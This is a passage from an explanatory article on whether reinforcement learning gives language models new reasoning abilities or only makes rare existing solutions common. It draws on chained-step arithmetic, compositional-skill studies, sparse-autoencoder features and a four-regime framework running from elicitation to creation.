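Wang and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If RL raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A model can therefore go from almost never solving a problem to solving it regularly without practicing the whole problem. Across models, the product of the step accuracies correlated strongly with success on chains (correlations of 0.69 to 0.96).

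The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the ability is new. At a success rate of 0.24%, a base model has a 27% chance of solving the chain at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. In this example RL makes a rare solution common, as the selection view predicts. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had mastered before.

Other studies found that RL often fails to teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, often above 69% accuracy, but they usually failed when one problem required two of those skills together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. The models had to work out how the skills in these problems fit together, whereas in a chain of operations the next step is given.

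*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that RL needs relevant earlier training to build on. In its experiments, a model was fine-tuned on single problems, with or without some two-part chains, and then trained with RL on chains of three to five. RL improved the model a lot if the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model knew each separate skill. The paper acknowledges a tension with work from 2025 in which RL did teach models to combine skills they already had. The result does agree with the synthetic experiments in which RL extended a skill to a new kind of story only if pre-training had included enough examples of that kind.

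### Features that appear during training

Researchers can also look for new ability inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used one to track how RL changed a model when the training problems were easy, medium or hard. Training on hard problems, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts, produced 35 "emerging" features that appeared with neither of the other sets. Easy problems produced 5 such features and medium ones 4.

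These features may have been present from the start, because a feature counted as emerging if its link to reasoning words grew stronger during training. They also didn't bring better reasoning. The model trained on hard problems scored 65.0% on MATH-500, while one trained on the full set scored 72.2%. RL on hard problems often strengthened features for surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry, and one rewarded answer was just the number 40, with no reasoning.

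Du and colleagues identified features that seem to matter for arithmetic and were already active in the base model's rare correct answers. Removing them from the RL model cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than a point. The arithmetic features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded in the base model. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. RL therefore seems to have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start, which doesn't fit neatly into either selection or new ability.

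### Four regimes between elicitation and creation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes replacing the choice between new ability and better selection with four regimes. It starts from a model's "accessible support", which is everything the model can practically produce with limited attempts and computation. Training that makes behavior within this range more reliable is elicitation, and training that extends the range is creation.

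Their mathematics describes RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀ is the base model's probability for a response y to a problem x, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the weight of each correct response by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. Selection alone would raise a base model's accuracy from 1% to 60%, but from 0.0001% to only 0.015%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and some RL runs, including the GSM8K experiments by Morris and colleagues, use no penalty.

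*Demonstration-covered elicitation* makes a behavior more consistent when the model already produces it easily and the training signal clearly points to it. Li and Liu give formatting and style as examples, so the early gains that Du and colleagues measured fall into this category. Training with random rewards probably does too, because random rewards can't pick out rare successes.

*Tail reweighting* makes rare successes common. The 29 GSM8K problems fit this description, and so does much of the gain that Zhang and colleagues studied, since the base model's pass@16 of 30% was well above the RL model's pass@1 of 19%. The 13-parameter updates are likely examples too, because so few parameters can encode little else.

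In *barrier-crossing discovery*, a solution depends on a run of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes. Search, tools or rewards for single steps can help the model complete them. The made-up algebra shows that there is no sharp boundary between this and tail reweighting. A chain of 20 steps succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts if each step succeeds 30% of the time, and about once in 1,250 if each succeeds 70% of the time. Training on single steps would then make it feasible to sample a solution that was practically impossible to find before.

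Rewriting problems can have a similar effect. In the experiments on difficulty, the researchers rewrote each hard problem to give the model the answer and ask for one of the numbers in the original question. Training on these versions raised accuracy on Minerva Math, a set of technical problems, from 15.8% to 26.5%, slightly higher than training on the full set did.

In an *unsupported regime*, neither the examples nor the model's own attempts ever show the behavior. RL on chains without any two-part examples and the problems in *OMEGA* that needed a new strategy both come close to this. The clearest case is the network with random weights, which could never have earned a first reward. No language model gives a solution exactly zero probability, so in practice "unsupported" means too unlikely to matter.

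The regimes don't correspond to training methods. Li and Liu point out that imitation can create an ability if the examples contain behavior that the student would almost never produce, and the student trained on 920 R1 traces may be such a case. They also accept that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support. Some of the algebra chains would count as out of the base model's reach at 128 attempts, but a researcher who allows 100,000 might say that RL only made their solutions more common.
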